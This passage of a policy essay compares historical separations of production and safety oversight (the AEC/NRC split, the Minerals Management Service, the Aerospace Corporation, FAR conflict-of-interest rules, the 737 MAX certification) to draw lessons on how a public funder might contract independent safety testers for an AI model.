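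Involving the contractor early is the most effective remedy for late findings, because the contractor can object to a design while it is still easy to change. Some of the contractor's effort will go into plans that the laboratory later abandons. The contractor may also become attached to a design it helped to shape, which brings back the problem of self-review. A funder with enough money could have one contractor advise during training and another test the result.

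Someone also has to be responsible for coordinating the developer's and the contractor's work. The developer could name an engineer who must answer the contractor's requests within two working days, and the funder could name an official who decides disputed repairs. The contractor should also be able to contact other staff directly, or the developer could use the engineer to control what the contractor learns.

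Before training begins, the funder needs to settle the log formats, the contractor's starting date and the duty to repair. It can't recover records that nobody kept, but it can add an embedded evaluator later if the work needs one.

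## What other industries found when they separated production from safety

The United States has moved safety work away from the people responsible for production several times, and has sometimes moved it back. Official inquiries into nuclear power, offshore drilling, military space launch and aircraft certification describe how staff behaved under both arrangements.

These cases can't show cause as clearly as the audit experiment in Gujarat did. Governments usually split an agency after a disaster, when they also tighten the rules and replace managers, and when frightened companies take more care. Disasters are also too rare for us to learn much by counting them. Suppose an industry has a one in 20 chance of a major accident each year. It would have a 60% chance of avoiding one for the next ten years if the split changed nothing, and a 78% chance if the split halved the risk. Ten years without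 a major accident is therefore weak evidence that a split worked. Changes in what inspectors and managers did afterwards are usually more informative.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. An early test of this dual role was Fermi 1, a reactor planned for Michigan. The AEC's own advisory committee on reactor safety had concerns about the project, but the AEC withheld the committee's report from Congress and Michigan's governor, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while his staff were still reviewing the licence application, and the AEC eventually issued a conditional permit.

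The AEC had no shareholders and no sales, but its research budget still shows effort substitution. By the late 1960s, reactors had grown so large that a melted core might break through the containment building. Safety then depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested properly. The AEC had planned an experimental reactor to test them, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which its chairman called a national priority. According to an official history by the NRC, which later took over as regulator, the AEC's regulatory staff and safety advisers complained without success.

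In small experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency coolant flowed out of the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the equipment differed from a real plant in other ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and Congress, because utilities wanted faster licences and its chairman was seeking the president's support for the breeder reactor. It also published interim cooling standards before its own task force had finished studying the problem. A public funder with a launch date could easily treat a worrying but unrepresentative test of an AI model the same way.

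Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency. Both started in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*), and the research agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. Safety was only one of the motives. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon wanted an agency that would license reactors faster, and a Senate report held by the Ford Library describes the law as a way to bring scattered energy research together.

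The NRC had the final say on safety, which the AEC's regulatory staff never had. Four years later, in March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, examined whether the split had changed the regulator. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* quotes a serving NRC commissioner who described the agency as still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the Kemeny Commission concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy had survived and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

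The inquiry also found that licensing so preoccupied the NRC that it neglected wider safety questions. The problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described had reappeared inside the safety agency, with licensing as the measured task. Staff could label a danger "generic" if it affected many plants, and then license each plant without resolving it. In 1976, the NRC's advisers recommended further study of possible accidents before Three Mile Island's second reactor began commercial operation. Staff labelled the issue generic, and the NRC licensed the reactor two years later without resolving it.

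Inspection was weak too. Shortly before the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor's main inspector completed an inspection by reading company records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. Another inspector had spent about five months trying to interest his office in an incident at a different plant, where operators had shut off emergency cooling water. He reached two of the commissioners a week before the Three Mile Island operators made a similar mistake.

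The accident changed the NRC more than the split had. Afterward, the NRC stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site, set stricter training requirements for operators, and opened an office to study reports from working plants. If reactors became safer in the 1980s, these reforms are at least as likely an explanation as the 1974 split. None of these inquiries isolates the split's effect on accidents.

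Critics argue that the split also had a downside, because a regulator with no responsibility for output loses little by refusing a good reactor. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), companies have started and finished only two new reactors since 1978, and an overly risk-averse NRC is to blame. The timing alone doesn't show that the NRC was responsible, because utilities were also cancelling orders as plants became far more expensive, and Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned the public against nuclear power.

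Power Magazine reports that in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) adds that Trump dismissed a commissioner, required White House review of all draft rules and passed some of the NRC's authority to the Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's promotional role. The NRC (2026) maintains that it has become faster without sacrificing safety. It is too soon to tell from accident records whether that is true. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* rightly notes that the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of government. Still, the statute that kept promotion and regulation in separate agencies for 50 years did not stop a president from bringing the two aims back together.

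This is the most relevant of the four cases for a government that both pays for an AI model and tests it. A separate tester would have made it harder to hide the cooling experiments. But a government that tracked how many models its tester cleared, or how quickly, could expect the same neglect of open problems that the Kemeny Commission found.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety on the rigs. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* puts public receipts from offshore energy at about $6.5 billion in 2011. An inspector who stopped a well therefore delayed revenue that the same agency had to collect.

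On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within weeks, the Interior Department began to break up the Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated offshore drilling. Hogue's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* notes that the agency already had management problems before the explosion.

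By October 2011, three bodies had replaced the Minerals Management Service (MMS). One collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leases and economic analysis, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement issued drilling permits and inspected rigs. BOEM's *The Reorganization of the Former MMS* gives the aim as more independence and budgetary autonomy for permitting engineers and inspectors. The split was incomplete because the leasing bureau kept the environmental studies that might count against a lease.

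Five years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, reviewed the safety bureau. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) concluded that restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement. According to Petroleum News, the GAO's explanation was that the bureau's leaders had designed reforms with little input from experienced regional staff and then failed to carry them out. The bureau's investigations unit had no electronic system for managing cases, so it was hard to tell whether it had improved anything.

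The Interior Department replied that creating the bureau had dealt with the old agency's conflicting responsibilities, according to Petroleum News. Both sides could be right, because an inspector who no longer answers to the people collecting royalties has one less reason to be lenient but still needs training, records and a manager who will act on a finding.

The GAO judged how well the bureau worked but did not estimate how the split affected accidents. That effect would be hard to estimate because the government changed many drilling rules at the same time. BP, which was responsible for the well, also lost tens of billions of dollars, giving other companies a strong reason to be careful.

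The bureau's budget problems are a warning for AI. Its revenue collections were falling and its inspection fees did not cover its needs. A fee on each frontier model would protect a government tester's budget from a hostile minister, but the tester would lose income if laboratories released fewer models, even if each model needed more testing. The rest of the case applies less directly to AI, because rig inspectors could draw on decades of engineering practice and AI testers cannot.

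### The Aerospace Corporation

In 1954, the US Air Force urgently needed a long-range missile. According to a historical document released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, neither industry nor the Air Force had enough skill to manage the project. The Air Force hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to provide systems engineering and technical direction, which meant working out how the parts should fit together and guiding the manufacturers who built them. A company in that position could steer work to its own factories, so the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from producing hardware, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts.

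Ramo-Wooldridge was a for-profit company, so the ban shut it out of a large market. The Air Force had already used a different solution for RAND, a research group that began inside the aircraft manufacturer Douglas. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*, the Air Force moved RAND to a new non-profit in 1948 because of concerns about conflicts of interest. In 1960 the Air Force did something similar for missiles and space by setting up the non-profit Aerospace Corporation.

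Aerospace left detailed systems engineering to private industry unless the Secretary of the Air Force made an exception, according to its first annual report, which The Black Vault has published. The report also stressed that Aerospace had to attract staff of high technical ability. Unlike an auditor who arrives for a few weeks, Aerospace could follow a rocket from design to launch.

The military had this outside adviser throughout the 1990s, but it cut back its checks on contractors as part of a wider effort to make procurement cheaper. Several launches failed in 1998 and 1999, including three involving the Titan IV. The president asked for an explanation, and Larry Welch, a retired general, led the inquiry, known as the Broad Area Review. According to the NRO's summary, the reviewers criticised the way procurement reform had changed "mission assurance", the checks meant to ensure that a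 launch succeeds. They recommended a return to earlier methods, with independent reviews, stronger systems engineering, clear accountability and more government involvement.

Other investigators emphasised different causes. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that a panel examining Lockheed Martin, which built the Titan IV, found that the company had saved money on quality control and lost experienced staff. Boeing (1999) said its own review had ruled out cost and schedule pressure as factors in its launch failures. That review concluded that checks suited to the company's mature Delta II rocket were inadequate for the new Delta III and Delta IV. Aviation Week's *BAR cites 'going-out-of-business' attitude in space launch failures* reports that the Broad Area Review also blamed that attitude in older rocket programmes that were ending.

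Rockets launch often enough for their success rate to be informative. If one launch in ten fails, 20 successes in a row will happen by luck only about 12% of the time. A run like that suggests that something has improved, but we can't tell from the run alone what it was. The military strengthened its checks while replacing its old rockets, and contractors made their own changes. No inquiry described here separates these effects. Aerospace also existed before, during and after the failures, so the case is better evidence about how much checking to do than about who should do it.

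A second technical authority can also distract a programme from basic checks. Eleazer's *Launch failures* describes an Atlas rocket with a faulty engine repair. Retired senior officials from Aerospace had raised concerns about two earlier Atlas failures and wanted untested modifications, and the meetings about them took up a great deal of the programme office's time. A simple inspection of the repaired engine would have revealed the fault, but nobody pushed for one.

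Aerospace is the best model for an AI safety contractor that needs to understand a system almost as well as its builder does. Aerospace had years to build that understanding, a sponsor that paid it directly, and no products of its own to sell. But when a rocket fails, it usually fails within minutes and in full view, so everyone learns which warnings were right. An AI safety contractor might give poor advice for years before anyone could tell.

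### Procurement rules on conflicts of interest

The ban on Ramo-Wooldridge making hardware has a modern equivalent in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most purchases by the American government. Its rules on organisational conflicts of interest are the closest existing template for a funder that hires one firm to build a model and another to check it. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* lists three kinds of conflict that legal decisions have developed from these rules. The table gives examples of each, based on the running case.

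| Conflict | What it means | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired objectivity | A firm's other interests could bias its advice or judgement | A laboratory's subsidiary tests the laboratory's model |
| Biased ground rules | A firm helps set the terms of a contract that it then competes for | A laboratory designs the benchmark that decides who gets the next grant |
| Unequal access to information | A firm learns something on one contract that gives it an unfair advantage in winning another | A tester studies a rival's training methods, then bids to build the next model |

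Under subpart 9.5 of the FAR, a firm that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a system without being responsible for building it generally can't supply that system or its major components. A firm also can't evaluate its own products for the government without safeguards for objectivity. But an official can accept a plan to reduce the conflict, such as a barrier between two divisions of one company, and an agency can waive a rule if applying it would not serve the government's interest. A funder in a hurry might be tempted to waive such a rule for a laboratory far ahead of its rivals.

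The rules were unsettled in 2026. Congress ordered an update in December 2022, including clearer definitions and examples, according to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. In January 2025, the government published a proposal in the Federal Register that would have defined the three conflicts and moved the subject from subpart 9.5 to part 3, on business ethics. The Trump administration then began a general overhaul of the FAR, and its new version of part 3 left the proposal out, according to Fox Rothschild.

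On June 23, 2026, the government proposed formal rules to carry out parts of the overhaul, including part 3 (Greenberg Traurig, *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process for Contractors' Proprietary Information*). The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026) still describes part 3 as covering personal conflicts of interest and does not mention organisational ones. Keeping builder and checker separate therefore still depended on the older rules and on how each official applied them.

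A public funder should write the prohibition into its own contracts. The FAR doesn't normally govern grants, so a funder that pays by grant would have to do this anyway. The prohibition should apply throughout the project, since a tester's ownership can change after the award, as Scale AI's did.

### The 737 MAX

In aircraft certification, the government did the opposite and gave part of its safety work to the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of aircraft. According to Good Morning America, it delegates some of this work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees, known as authorised representatives, who checked designs on the FAA's behalf.

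The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in all, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor gave a false reading.

In an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives did not tell the FAA about problems that could have affected safety, AirInsight reports. In 2016, for example, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator,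 though federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test pilot's response time, and the rules did not require it to.

Delegation doesn't fully explain the FAA's failures on the 737 MAX. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those experts were public employees whom Boeing could not dismiss, so fully public testing would not have stopped managers from overruling them. Investigators found similar deference among bank supervisors in New York.

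Congress changed the law in December 2020. The House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) describes the work on it as bipartisan. The law kept delegation but put it under closer control. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers have to disclose more about safety-critical systems. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its representatives had left managers fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and lay-offs.

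The law's effect on accidents is unknown because regulators had also grounded the 737 MAX for more than a year and a half, Boeing had rewritten the software, and the pandemic had cut the number of flights. A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024 because bolts were missing, which is better evidence about Boeing's manufacturing than about how the FAA approves designs.

The House investigation supports part of the developers' argument for in-house checking. The representative who raised the concern in 2016 worked at Boeing and knew the aircraft. An outsider might never have noticed the problem, and the failure was that the warning never left the company. A public funder could therefore pay a few named engineers inside the laboratory. They would have a duty to report to the funder and would be protected from the laboratory's decisions on pay and dismissal.

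*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators, instead imagines an independent company that has to guarantee the safety of a new aircraft and show that a typical pilot can learn to fly it within a day. Such a company would have a reason to test the aircraft's new software with ordinary pilots, even if no rule required it. The paper also warns that unless governments pay what proper regulation costs, they will keep handing safety work to manufacturers.

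### Standards that leave out the danger

The 737 MAX met the rules and was still unsafe, and something similar had happened earlier at Three Mile Island. A relief valve there stuck open and let coolant escape, which began to threaten the core. The NRC focused mostly on equipment listed as "safety-related", and the Kemeny Commission found that the relief valve was not on the list because a second valve behind it could block the flow, while the second valve was left off because the relief valve was in front of it.

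Nuclear power and aviation had far more settled standards than AI has. Nuclear engineers understood the physics of a reactor, and the FAA had certified aircraft for decades. Yet no office at the NRC was responsible for examining a plant as a whole or how operators and machines worked together, and the Three Mile Island accident developed in those areas. AI testers have the same problem, but worse, because most safety benchmarks cover only risks defined in advance.

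Researchers often use the NRC and FAA as examples of how to oversee AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and describes it as quite optimistic. Affirmative safety, an idea borrowed from nuclear regulation, requires a developer to show that particular risks are below a set threshold before going ahead. This suits a checker who knows less than the builder, because the builder has to produce the evidence. But someone still has to choose the threshold and notice what the evidence leaves out. A separate agency with inexperienced staff could approve a weak safety case because it is well written.

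For that reason, I would give the most weight to the space case when designing an AI safety contractor, even though its statistics provide little evidence about separation. The Air Force paid for a permanent group of engineers who knew the rockets but didn't sell them. An AI funder would need to start building such a group well before the group has to judge its first model, and give it time to examine parts of the system that no standard covers.
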